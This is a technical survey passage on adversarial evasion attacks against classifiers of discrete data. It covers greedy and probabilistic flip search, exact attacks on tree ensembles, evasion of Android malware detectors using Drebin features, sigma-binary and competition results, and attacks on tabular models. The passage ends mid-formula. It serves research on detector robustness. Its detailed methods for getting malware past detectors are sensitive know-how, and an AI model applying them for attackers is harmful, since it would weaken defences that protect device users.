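The best attack adds a and b. Greedy search adds c first, because it gives the largest immediate reduction, and then d, because adding a or b alone still has no effect. With a budget of two flips, the search ends at 0.1 and the attack fails. A search that stops when no single flip helps never succeeds, while one that continues may eventually add a and b and report four flips when two were enough.

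The gradient does not help either, because the partial derivative with respect to a is −2b, which is zero as long as b is absent. A beam search of width three would find the answer here. It would keep c, d and either a or b after the first step, then add the missing one of the pair in the second. But if the detector had fifty features with small independent effects like those of c and d, they would fill any beam of width fifty or less and leave no room for a or b.

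### Why the general problem is hard

Lei and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of at most k replacements is NP-hard for classifiers in general. It is NP-hard even for some classifiers whose output is a convex function, although convexity usually makes optimisation easier. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

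A simple made-up detector shows the connection. Suppose an attacker can add four features, which are assigned the numbers 5, 8, 13 and 19. The detector's score is the squared distance between 21 and the total of the added features, and it flags every app whose score isn't zero. Greedy search adds 19 first, which brings the total within 2 of the target, and then gets stuck because any further addition would move the total farther from 21. Adding 8 and 13 instead would evade the detector. An algorithm that could quickly evade every detector of this kind could also quickly solve every subset-sum problem, and no such algorithm is known.

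*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) and *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) both describe the attacker's task as an NP-hard knapsack problem. The comparison fits a linear detector when flips have unequal costs, as in the example of A and B. It fits less well when every flip costs 1, because a knapsack with items of equal weight is easy to fill by taking the most valuable items first. The difficulty then comes from interactions between features.

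NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast method works for every classifier, but the classifiers people train in practice may be easier to attack.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search does well if flips have diminishing returns. Let g(S) be the most that the attacker can gain by changing only features in the set S, for example the largest reduction in the detector's score. The function g is submodular if adding a feature to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

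g(X ∪ {i}) − g(X) ≥ g(Y ∪ {i}) − g(Y) whenever X is part of Y and i is outside Y

The gain never falls as S grows, since the attacker may leave some features in S unchanged. A classic result guarantees that, for functions with both properties, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain for the same number of flips.

The guarantee only covers the gain, so greedy search can still fail where the best set of flips would succeed. Suppose the model gives the wrong class a probability near zero, and the best three flips would raise it by 0.7. Greedy search is guaranteed to raise it by at least 0.44, which might not be enough to change the prediction of a two-class model that switches at 0.5.

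Lei and colleagues prove that the property holds, under certain conditions, for two simplified text classifiers. One is a convolutional network, which scans a text through a short moving window, but this version omits the usual softmax and dropout layers. The other is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, and whose memory here is a single number. Recurrent networks used in practice have a much larger memory. The model that HotFlip attacked, for example, has 500 units in each layer. Orsini and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for greedy attacks require a classifier with no negative parameters, which they consider unrealistic.

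A weaker guarantee covers more models. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* uses the submodularity ratio γ to measure how close a function comes to having diminishing returns. For a starting set S and a group of features A, the sum of the gains from adding each feature in A to S separately is divided by the gain from adding them all together. γ is the smallest such ratio over all choices of S and A. Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best gain, which is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 18% for γ = 0.2.

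In the earlier example, a and b each gain nothing alone but gain 2 together, so the ratio is 0 / 2 = 0 and the guarantee is 0%. This is consistent with greedy search failing there. *Attackability Characterization* proves a lower bound on γ for classifiers whose output does not curve too sharply. For a large network, this bound may be too close to zero to be of much practical use.

### Searching over probabilities

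An attacker can also adjust the probabilities of all possible flips together instead of choosing flips one at a time. PCAA, an attack by Xu and colleagues, does this by giving every position a probability for each value it might take. For example, a field might keep its original value with probability 0.9 and take each of two other values with probability 0.05. The attack looks for probabilities that produce a high loss on average but few changes.

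PCAA starts each round by drawing random inputs from the current probabilities. An ordinary random draw has no useful derivative, because a slight change in a probability usually leaves the drawn category the same. It therefore uses the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and turns the result into an almost one-hot vector that varies smoothly with the probabilities. The attacker can then calculate how the average loss changes with each probability and adjust all the probabilities in the direction that raises the loss.

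PCAA uses a penalty to keep the number of flips down. It adds up −log of the probability that each position keeps its original value, and penalizes any amount by which the total exceeds a limit. If each of 20 fields keeps its value with probability 0.9, the total is 2.1, close to the expected two flips. But the total overcounts changes that are nearly certain. A field that changes with probability 0.99 adds 4.6, although it can account for only one flip. The limit is therefore only a rough budget, and Xu and colleagues try several limits for each input. They draw 100 samples for each limit, and the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies any sample that stays within the true budget.

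An attacker who works with probabilities can find combinations that greedy search misses. In the example with four features, if the attacker adds each one independently with probability p, the average score is 1 − 2p² − 0.6p − 0.3p. The slope with respect to the probability of a is −2p, which is no longer zero. If p starts at 0.1, the slope for a is −0.2, so c still looks better at −0.6. If p starts at 0.5, the slope for a is −1, so the pair looks best. PCAA can therefore find such pairs, but its success may depend on the starting probabilities.

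Xu and colleagues compared PCAA with attacks that pick the most influential features and then search among them exhaustively or greedily. They ran the comparison on intrusion records with 20 fields, news text treated as characters, and DNA fragments of 60 positions.

| Data and budget | Exhaustive search of selected features | Greedy search | Greedy search guided by gradients | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
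| Intrusion records, 2 flips | 81.2% in 2,028 s | 71.3% in 38 s | 63.7% in 2.0 s | 80.5% in 14 s |
| News text, 4 flips | 83.1% in 19,160 s | 74.5% in 16 s | 67.5% in 0.6 s | 84.7% in 18 s |
| DNA fragments, 5 flips | 92.6% in 8.3 s | 83.7% in 0.9 s | 80.5% in 0.04 s | 92.9% in 3.0 s |

The percentages are attack success rates and the times are averages. PCAA roughly matched exhaustive search and beat greedy search by about 9 or 10 percentage points, which suggests that interactions between flips matter on real data as well as in constructed examples. Gradient guidance made greedy search much faster but less successful in all three cases.

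The exhaustive search covered only the selected features, so its results were not a true optimum. On news text with a single flip, it succeeded for 41.2% of inputs and PCAA for 46.3%. A full search of all single flips would have done at least as well as PCAA, so selecting features in advance must have excluded some that worked. The best possible success rates at larger budgets are unknown and could be higher than either method's.

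PCAA is one of several attacks that use fractional values as an intermediate step. Sigma-binary, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack on malware detectors, also works with fractional changes before converting them into whole flips.

### Searching with queries alone

A black-box attacker has no gradients, so they have to measure the effect of flips by submitting changed inputs. *AdvCat* includes three search methods for doing this, which work on any classifier that takes categorical inputs and returns confidence scores.

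The most thorough of these is forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS). Unlike ordinary greedy search, it can drop an earlier flip that has become unhelpful, because it tries each new flip together with every subset of the features it has already selected. The number of subsets doubles each round. For n features with m values each, Orsini and colleagues count (n − t) × m × 2ᵗ queries in round t, starting from t = 0. With 20 features of 10 values each, that is 200 queries in the first round, 2,560 in the fifth, and 5,220 across the first five. FSGS would still choose c and then d in the earlier example, because dropping flips does not make a or b useful alone.

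Stochastic greedy search saves queries by testing only a random selection of features in each round. With five features per round, the same search takes 1,550 queries. The third method chooses among features as a gambler might choose among slot machines while learning which one pays best. It scores each feature by its average gain so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the search tries that feature more often. It tests every feature at the start, which takes 200 queries in the example, and then needs only one query per round.

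Orsini and colleagues compared the methods on six fake-news classifiers, allowing each method to change 10% of the words in short political statements. One of the classifiers, a convolutional network that uses word representations from the language model BERT, was about 61% accurate before the attack. FSGS reduced its accuracy to 20%, the random version to 16%, and the slot-machine method to 33%. The random version beat FSGS on all six classifiers, although its theoretical guarantee is weaker. This is probably because each attack was limited to 1,000 seconds, and FSGS, which is slower, was more likely to run out of time.

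The same study attacked DeepLog, an intrusion detector that predicts the next entry in a computer's event log. Changing up to five entries in a window of ten made all its predictions wrong on two datasets. The attacker could change half the window, which makes the result less striking.

The theorem in *AdvCat* for the two greedy methods only limits how far the result can fall short of the best attack, although the abstract calls the assessment "provably optimal". That limit depends on the submodularity ratio. When the ratio is zero, the limit doesn't rule out a failed attack, even one that leaves the classifier as confident as possible in the correct class. The theory behind the slot-machine method assumes that each feature's average reward stays the same, but the effect of a flip can change as other features change.

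Bao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own attack, FEAT, which combines the slot-machine method with gradients. FEAT uses the gradient to select the most influential features, searches among them for a limited number of rounds, then repeats the process with a fresh gradient. They find, but do not prove, that payoffs are roughly stable over such short periods. They report that FEAT uses a tenth to a third as much computation as rival attacks, though it needs white-box access.

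### Exact search on decision trees

Many detectors and credit models are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether a feature is present, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees into a score and compares it with a threshold. The score changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the first-order estimate is useless. But *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) showed that these jumps make an exact search possible.

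Their method translates the trees into an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables have to be whole numbers. A small tree shows how this works. Suppose the tree first asks whether feature a is present. If not, it gives +1, which means malicious. If a is present, it asks about b, and gives +1 if b is absent and −1 if b is present. Let p_a and p_b be 1 if the attacker's app has the feature, and let l₁, l₂ and l₃ stand for the three leaves in that order, each equal to 1 if the app reaches it. The app starts with neither feature, and the program is

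minimise p_a + p_b

subject to:

- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1, because an app reaches exactly one leaf;
- p_a = l₂ + l₃, because only apps with a reach the second question;
- l₃ ≤ p_b ≤ 1 − l₂, because the answer about b decides between the last two leaves;
- l₁ + l₂ − l₃ < 0, because the total has to count as harmless.

The last condition forces l₃ to be 1, so both features must be present and the minimum is two flips. Flipping either feature alone leaves the score at +1, so greedy search would gain nothing by starting with either.

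A real ensemble has many trees that share the same p variables, and a solver searches for the consistent assignment that changes the input least. It discards a group of assignments once it can show that none is better than the best one found so far. If it finishes, its answer is the smallest attack possible under the stated rules. The program can also give flips unequal weights and include some of the feasibility rules from the previous section, such as requiring exactly one coordinate of a one-hot field to be set.

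The problem is still hard in the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input makes a tree ensemble give the opposite answer is NP-complete, even if the attacker may change every feature. They rewrite a logic puzzle as an ensemble with one tree per condition. With 13 conditions, each tree gives +1 if its condition holds and −13 if it fails, so the total is positive only if the input satisfies all 13.

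The solver found the exact minimum change needed to fool a model of 1,000 boosted trees and a random forest of 80 trees. The models distinguished handwritten twos from sixes, and the test covered 100 images that all the models had classified correctly. Fooling the tree ensembles took smaller changes than fooling the other models tested, including a neural network, although the ensembles were among the most accurate. The experiment shows that exact search is feasible for tree ensembles of realistic size. It does not measure how robust malware detectors are, because the inputs were greyscale images, in which an attacker may set each pixel independently.

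Kantchelian and colleagues also give a fast greedy alternative, which repeatedly changes the single best feature until the prediction switches. To find that feature, it follows only the branches of each tree that the input could reach with at most one change. They used this search to generate more than 11 million altered images while training a hardened version of the boosted trees.

The exact solver had not finished with the hardened model after a day. The researchers then started the solver from the greedy solution and recorded the best attack it found within an hour. In these attacks, fooling the hardened model took more changed pixels than fooling any other model they tested. But these pixel counts are only upper bounds on the minimum, so some of the apparent improvement could reflect a harder search rather than a more robust model.

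## How few added features make a malware detector miss?

In published tests, an attacker typically needs to change only four features to get malware past an unprotected neural network. With 25 changes, almost all malware gets past a standard linear detector. Detectors designed to resist such attacks withstand more changes, but they still miss more than half of the malware they would otherwise catch when the attacker can make 50. Most of these figures come from tests on feature vectors, where the attacker does not have to build a working app.

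### The Drebin features

Most of the tests use the Drebin features, which form eight sets, four from an app's manifest and four from its code. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) gives the size of each set in the original Drebin dataset.

| Feature set | What it records | Source | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
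| Hardware components | Hardware the app asks to use, such as the camera | Manifest | 4,513 |
| Requested permissions | Permissions the app asks for | Manifest | 3,812 |
| App components | Names of the app's parts, such as background services | Manifest | 218,951 |
| Filtered intents | Kinds of messages the app responds to | Manifest | 6,379 |
| Restricted API calls | Calls to system functions that need a permission | Code | 733 |
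| Used permissions | Permissions the code actually uses | Code | 70 |
| Suspicious API calls | Calls that reach sensitive data, such as the device's identity | Code | 315 |
| Network addresses | Addresses that appear in the code | Code | 310,447 |

Grosse and colleagues report a total of 545,333 features, slightly more than the sum of these rows. About 97% of the features are component names and network addresses, and most of the addresses occur in only one app.

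The average app in the dataset has 48 features, and the average malicious app has 62. An attacker who can only add features still has more than half a million to choose from. Twenty additions change less than 0.004% of the vector but increase the number of features in an average malicious app by about a third.

### Early measurements

Grosse and colleagues trained 35 neural networks on 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps, then attacked them with a greedy search that used gradients to choose which manifest features to add. The search stopped when the network classified the app as benign, when no addition seemed to help, or after 20 additions. They chose the cap of 20 to keep an app of average size within the normal range. A malicious app with 62 features would end up with at most 82, and the middle half of the malware has between 35 and 83.

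The attack success rate ranged from 35.31% to 84.05% across networks, and the average number of added features from 10.5 to 17.8. Small differences in training had a large effect. Two networks, each with two layers of ten units, had success rates of 55.88% and 84.05%. The only stated difference was that malware made up 40% of each training batch for the first and 50% for the second.

Some of the apparent robustness came with more false alarms. The three networks that were hardest to fool flagged about 6% to 7% of benign apps. Attacks succeeded 75% and 78% of the time against two networks that flagged only 0.3%. But the easiest network to fool flagged 5.1% of benign apps.

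Grosse and colleagues found that training a detector on fewer features usually made it easier to fool. When they trained networks on manifest features alone, the attack success rate rose as high as 99%, compared with about 62% for the ordinary networks. They suggest that this happens because each remaining feature has more influence on the answer.

A later test in Podschwadt and Takabi's *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) suggests the opposite. It applied the same attack, limited to 25 added features, to a network that used only 500 Drebin features. The network missed 33% of the malware, including about 6% that it missed without any attack. The same kind of network, trained on a much smaller dataset of 398 apps and 330 permission features, missed all the attacked malware. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that selecting 500 features gave the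 attack fewer features to choose from. The two studies used different networks and selected features differently, so neither shows that reducing the number of features has a consistent effect.

The Drebin model may also be weaker than the 33% suggests. The attack made an average of 1.89 changes, far below the limit. If this average includes failed attempts, most of them must have ended early because no single addition seemed to help. A search that could find useful combinations of additions might have succeeded more often.

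Other detectors failed after even fewer changes. *GBKPA and AuxShield Addressing Adversarial Robustness and Transferability in Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes an attack that used five changes and fooled 28 detectors an average of 77% of the time. These detectors relied on permissions and intents, a much narrower set of features than Drebin uses. The same paper proposes a defence that reduced the average to 3.25%. Later work on another defence shows how much a low figure can rise under stronger attacks.

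### The 2025 competition

The Robust Android Malware Detection competition (ELSA-RAMD) tested several detectors in the same way. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised it as part of a European research project on secure AI. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, whose DeepTrust system won the feature-vector track, report the results.

Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The organisers tested the detectors on newer apps from 2020 to 2022, 5,000 of them benign and 1,250 malicious. The 1% false-positive limit meant that a detector could flag at most 50 of the benign apps. The organisers measured the detection rate with no attack and with budgets of 25, 50 and 100 flips, and ranked the entrants by their results at 100.

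The attack used a genetic algorithm to search over lists of feature changes, starting with lists drawn from features found in benign apps. In each round, the algorithm ran the detector on the changed vectors, favoured the lists that lowered the maliciousness score most, and combined and altered them to make new ones. It could remove some types of feature as well as add them, so the budget counts both additions and removals.

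| Detector | False-positive rate | No attack | 25 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.32% | 43.28% | 33.84% | 19.92% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.36% | 14.96% | 10.64% | 5.44% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.36% | 4.16% | 3.28% | 2.32% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.60% | 4.56% | 1.20% | 0.24% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.28% | 0.48% | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| XGBoost | 0.12% | 73.36% | 0.16% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
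| Random forest | 0.40% | 54.40% | 5.28% | 3.36% | 2.48% |

The last four columns are detection rates. "Drebin" here means the original linear Drebin detector. Sec-SVM and SVM-CB are also linear, but Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, and SVM-CB limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from new data in stages. XGBoost is a widely used program for building boosted decision trees. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues added XGBoost and the random forest, which were not competition entries.

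The Drebin detector caught 966 of the 1,250 malicious apps with no attack, but only six after 25 flips. XGBoost fell from 917 to two. Neither drop could have been predicted from performance on unaltered apps, where Drebin was only about one percentage point behind DeepTrust and XGBoost had the lowest false-positive rate.

DeepTrust, which passes apps through a sequence of differently trained neural networks, caught 979 malicious apps with no attack, 541 with 25 feature flips, and 249 with 100. At 100 flips, it caught 3.7 times as many as Sec-SVM, the runner-up, but still missed four out of five.

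The false-positive limit also affected the results. One of the networks inside DeepTrust, used alone, had a detection rate of 47.04% at 25 flips, compared with 43.28% for the whole system. But it flagged 1.70% of benign apps, so the competition would have excluded it. At 100 flips, its detection rate fell to 12.40%.

The detectors' worst-case detection rates could be lower than these, because a genetic algorithm can miss attacks that exist. This matters most for DeepTrust, which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues designed to frustrate attacks that use the detector's scores to improve step by step, as the competition's attack does. An attacker who knew the detector's parameters might need fewer flips.

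The competition also doesn't show how few flips are enough, because its smallest budget was 25 flips. Some apps that got past Drebin or XGBoost may have needed only two or three. An attack that minimises the number of flips is better suited to finding out.

### The sigma-binary attack

Sigma-binary, by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, is a white-box attack that looks for the fewest feature changes that make a detector classify malware as benign. It uses gradients, but the number of changed features (the L0 distance) has no useful gradient. Moving a feature from 0 to 0.01 raises the L0 distance from 0 to 1, and moving it further doesn't change the distance.

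The attack therefore replaces the Hamming distance with a smooth approximation:

d̃(x, x′) = δ₁² / (δ₁² + σ) + … + δ_d² / (δ_d² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change in feature i, and σ is a small positive number. If σ is 0.001, a full flip counts as 0.999, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Together, 100 changes of 0.1 equal one full flip in L2 distance but count as about 91 here, so the approximation discourages the attack from spreading a change thinly over many features.

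Sigma-binary minimises the sum of two terms:

L(x′) + d̃(x, x′) / d

L is the detector's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", with a lower limit so that the attack gains nothing by pushing far past the decision boundary. Dividing the approximate distance by the number of features, d, keeps the second term between 0 and 1, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the right balance between the terms for every app. If a defence has a second detector that looks for signs of tampering, the attack adds a penalty for triggering it and adjusts the size of the penalty by trial.

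The search starts from the original vector and takes up to 10,000 steps against the gradient. After each step, it sets changes smaller than a cutoff back to zero. The cutoff rises when the current vector fools the detector, which makes the attack sparser, and falls otherwise. Once the sum stops improving, the attack varies how far past the boundary it has to go, because the best fractional vector may not lead to the best binary one.

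### Rounding to whole flips

A feature is either present or absent, so the attack must convert its fractional changes into flips. Earlier studies used two simple methods. One rounds each value to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The other rounds at random, so that 0.7 becomes 1 70% of the time.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's method, prioritized binary rounding, starts again from the original vector. It ignores features whose fractional change is below a threshold and sorts the rest from largest change to smallest. It then flips them one at a time in that order, running the detector after each flip, and stops as soon as the detector returns "benign". Jafari and Shameli-Sendi say the order also reflects each feature's importance to the model, but their algorithm sorts only by the size of the change.

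Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 1.0 and flags any app that scores 0 or higher. The attacker can add features a, b and c, which have weights −1.4, −0.9 and −0.6, and the search has raised these features to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. The fractional vector scores −0.17, so it evades detection.

Rounding at 0.5 returns all three features to 0, so the attack fails. Random rounding succeeds when it adds feature a or both of the others, which happens about 52% of the time. Prioritized rounding adds feature a first, which lowers the score to −0.4, and stops after that one flip.

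Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured the benefit by applying the three methods to the results of two existing attacks. Sigma-zero is designed to change few features, while the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the L2 distance small. They tested an ordinary neural network and three defended ones. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA are trained on attacked samples, with AT-MaxMA using a mixture of attacks. PAD-SMA adds a second detector and trains both parts on attacked samples.

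| Detector | Sigma-zero, better simple method | Sigma-zero, prioritized | Carlini–Wagner, better simple method | Carlini–Wagner, prioritized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.88% | 100% | 49.45% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 78.64% | 85.95% | 26.10% | 68.36% |
| AT-MaxMA | 81.31% | 92.56% | 37.18% | 65.37% |
| PAD-SMA | 69.91% | 79.64% | 8.25% | 36.82% |

The figures are attack success rates with no limit on the number of flips. Rounding made the largest difference to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tends to make many small changes that end just past the decision boundary, where simple rounding undoes them. A defender who tested PAD-SMA with this attack and simple rounding would have recorded an attack success rate of 8.25%, and might have credited the defence for attack failures that the rounding caused.

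### How the defences held up

The full sigma-binary attack needed very few flips against an undefended network. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran it on malware from MalScan, a dataset of 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious. They left out some easily changed Drebin features, such as package names, and kept the 10,000 most common of the rest.

| Detector | False-positive rate | At most 10 flips | At most 50 flips | No limit | Median flips |
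|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

The three middle columns show attack success rates, and the median covers only successful attacks. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe the first budget as "fewer than 10" flips, but their definition includes exactly 10.

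They also tested four defences that add a second detector to an ordinary network without training the network on attacked samples. These defences were no harder to evade than the network alone. The median number of flips needed was still four, and ten flips were enough for 91% to 97% of the malware. The attacker knew about the second detector and took it into account.

Against PAD-SMA, the attack succeeded for only 3.32% of the malware when it ignored the second detector, which flagged nearly all the changed vectors as suspicious. The success rate rose to 94.56% when the attack took that detector into account. The lower rate is therefore relevant only if an attacker can't find out about the second detector.

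Sigma-binary succeeded against PAD-SMA 94.56% of the time, while attacks in earlier tests succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also tuned several existing attacks to each defence and ran them for 10,000 steps with the new rounding method. The most successful of these attacks reached 79.90%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from running known attacks more carefully, and sigma-binary adds about 15 percentage points.

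The best defence depends on how many flips the attacker is allowed. AT-MaxMA does better than PAD-SMA at 10 and 50 flips, and its median is more than twice as high, but PAD-SMA is slightly ahead when flips are unlimited. A study that reported only the unlimited success rate would rank the two in the opposite order from one that reported the rate at 50 flips.

Both defences also flag many harmless apps. PAD-SMA's false-positive rate is 10.43% if it treats every suspicious app as malicious. If it sets suspicious apps aside for further checks, the rate falls to 7.86%, but 4.56% of all samples are left undecided. Both rates are far above the competition's 1% limit. Lowering the rate usually requires stronger evidence before an app is flagged, which would also make malware easier to hide. For this reason, and because the data and attacks differ, PAD-SMA's figures can't be compared directly with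 DeepTrust's.

### Attacks on vectors and on apps

In another track of the competition, the attack modified real apps. The attacker did not know the model or its features. A genetic algorithm chose from edits already checked to confirm that the app could still be built. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report detection rates for this track alongside those for feature vectors.

| Detector | No attack | Feature vectors, 100 flips | Real apps |
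|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.32% | 19.92% | 77.68% |
| C-PCT | 59.20% | 0.24% | 35.84% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.36% | 5.44% | 11.68% |
| SVM-CB | 75.36% | 2.32% | 4.88% |
| Drebin | 77.28% | 0.00% | 3.76% |

C-PCT's rate with no attack was 59.60% in the feature-vector track. DeepTrust was not an official entrant in the app track, and its developers evaluated it separately.

Every detector did better against modified apps than against modified feature vectors, as we would expect if many of the vectors that fool a detector do not correspond to any app the attacker can build. But the protection was very uneven. Drebin still lost almost all its ability to detect malware, while DeepTrust caught only eight fewer apps than with no attack.

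Some detectors also rank differently in the two tracks. C-PCT had one of the lowest detection rates on feature vectors, at 0.24%, but the highest rate among the official entrants on real apps. A defender choosing between C-PCT and Sec-SVM from the feature-vector results alone would pick the one that did worse in the more realistic test.

Some of the gap may come from the search rather than the apps themselves. Testing a candidate in the app track meant building a new app and running the whole detection process on it, which takes much longer than changing a vector. DeepTrust's 77.68% shows that this particular search usually failed to evade it.

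The budgets in the two tracks may not be equivalent either. In the feature-vector track, 100 changes are exactly 100 flipped features. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also describe the app track's limit as 100 modified features, but the search in that track selects edits to the app, which can change other features as a side effect.

The same problem arises in any study that limits how many code fragments an attacker may insert. Ten fragments with 15 features each could flip up to 150 features, so a success rate for ten fragments can't be compared with sigma-binary's rate for ten flips unless the researchers also count the flipped features.

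## How few changed fields flip a model of tabular data?

Attacks designed to change few fields usually need to change two to four in a table with 10 to 13. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) report these averages in *CaFA* for successful attacks on ordinary neural networks. Many other published counts are higher, often because the attack came from image research and could change every field slightly.

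### Attacks borrowed from image research

For *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues ran five such attacks on 11 datasets. Three (Adult, COMPAS and Electricity) contain both numerical and categorical fields, and the other eight contain only numbers. They attacked logistic regression (a linear model), an ordinary neural network, and two transformers, TabTransformer and FTTransformer, which use attention to relate fields to each other.

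Three of the attacks limit the largest change to any coordinate (the L∞ norm). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every coordinate once by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point nearby. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead keep the L2 distance from the original input small. None of the five attacks limits how many fields change.

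All five attacks had high success rates on Electricity. Carlini–Wagner, often the weakest, came close to 100% against three of the four models. On Adult and COMPAS, the L∞ attacks did better than the other two. The transformers withstood larger changes than the other models, particularly on Adult.

These success rates count every record that ends up misclassified, apparently including those the model got wrong before the attack. Logistic regression was only 64% accurate on the Higgs dataset, so its success rate there would start at 36% with no changes. A badly tuned attack can also make a model look robust. BIM's success rate against FTTransformer on the MiniBooNE dataset fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew, although a larger budget only gives an attacker more options. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues used more, smaller steps.

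On the numerical datasets, the L∞ attacks usually changed 80% to 100% of the fields. Carlini–Wagner changed fewer on MiniBooNE, about 3 to 14 of the 50 fields (5% to 28%). On the mixed datasets, most attacks on the neural networks and transformers changed numerical fields and left categorical ones almost untouched. FGSM and BIM changed 99% of Electricity's numerical coordinates and none of its categorical ones. DeepFool changed 40% to 74% of the numerical coordinates and at most 0.4% of the categorical ones.

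*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* gives average counts instead of shares. These are its results for a neural network.

| Dataset | Numerical fields | Categorical fields | Changed by FGSM | Changed by DeepFool | Accuracy before attack | DeepFool success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4 | 8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| German Credit | 5 | 15 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 79.0% | 80.7% |
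| COMPAS | 4 | 7 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 97.4% | 96.9% |

In every row, the number of changed fields is close to the number of numerical fields, whether that is 4 or 30. The counts therefore reflect how the attacks work more than how fragile the models are. An attack may change 30 fields slightly even when changing fewer would flip the prediction.

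The success rates are also close to the original accuracy, probably because the attacks reversed almost every prediction. All five tasks have two classes, so a reversed prediction is wrong exactly when the original was right, and reversing every prediction would make the share of misclassified records equal the original accuracy. If that is what happened, the attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of the records that the model had classified correctly.

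### Why these attacks leave categories alone

Switching a one-hot category moves the input an L2 distance of 1.41, the same as moving two numerical fields across a full range of 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker can fool a model either by switching one category or by moving six numerical fields by 0.15 each. The six changes have an L2 distance of 0.15 × √6 = 0.37, so an attack that minimises L2 distance would change six fields instead of one.

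The distances in *TabAttackBench* are consistent with this. On Adult, the average L2 distance was at most 0.13 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.41 for DeepFool, both far less than the distance produced by switching one category.

FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the change to each coordinate rather than minimising L2, but the effect is similar. With a limit of 0.3, the coordinate for the original category can fall only from 1 to 0.7, and the others can rise only from 0 to 0.3. Converting the result back into a category by taking the largest coordinate therefore always gives the original one. These attacks cannot switch the category at any limit below 0.5.

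The L∞ attacks can still shift categorical coordinates by fractions, and sometimes did. He and colleagues found that the attacks changed 40% to 52% of these coordinates against logistic regression. Adult encodes eight categorical fields in 99 coordinates, so validly switching all eight would change only 16 coordinates, or about 16%. Many of the altered rows must therefore have contained invalid codes.

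PGD also changed about half of the categorical coordinates when attacking the neural networks and transformers, while FGSM and BIM changed almost none. He and colleagues attribute this to the way PGD returns each step to the permitted range, but PGD's random start may be a simpler explanation. It shifts even coordinates that don't affect the prediction, and if the attack resets negative values to 0, about half of the coordinates that began at 0 would remain changed.

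FGSM changed categories in logistic regression but not in the networks. The size of a one-hot change does not explain this difference, because the same kind of limit applied to both. One possible explanation is that the networks convert each code back into a category before using it, which would remove the gradient that FGSM follows.

DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so it can switch a category when changing the numbers is not enough. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, DeepFool attacked a neural network and changed marital status in 16.8% of records in the Adult dataset, race in 10.0% and sex in 5.3%. The study classes all three fields as immutable, so a real attacker could not use these changes.

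### How CaFA reduces the number of changes

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed CaFA to produce valid rows with few changes. It is a white-box attack on neural networks with three stages.

The attack begins with TabPGD, a version of PGD adapted to the type of each field. It scales each step to the field's range and rounds whole-number fields after every step. Numerical fields can change by at most one thirtieth of their range, so a field that runs from 0 to 300 can change by at most 10.

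TabPGD handles categories by adding up their gradients over several steps. Suppose that, over three steps, the gradients for "self-employed" are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and those for "unemployed" are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.1. The totals are 0.6 and 0.4. If "salaried" has a lower total, the attack switches the whole field to "self-employed" in one move, without passing through invalid fractional values.

The next stage, CWL0, removes changes that contribute little. It gives every field i the score

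pᵢ = gᵢ δᵢ / Rᵢ

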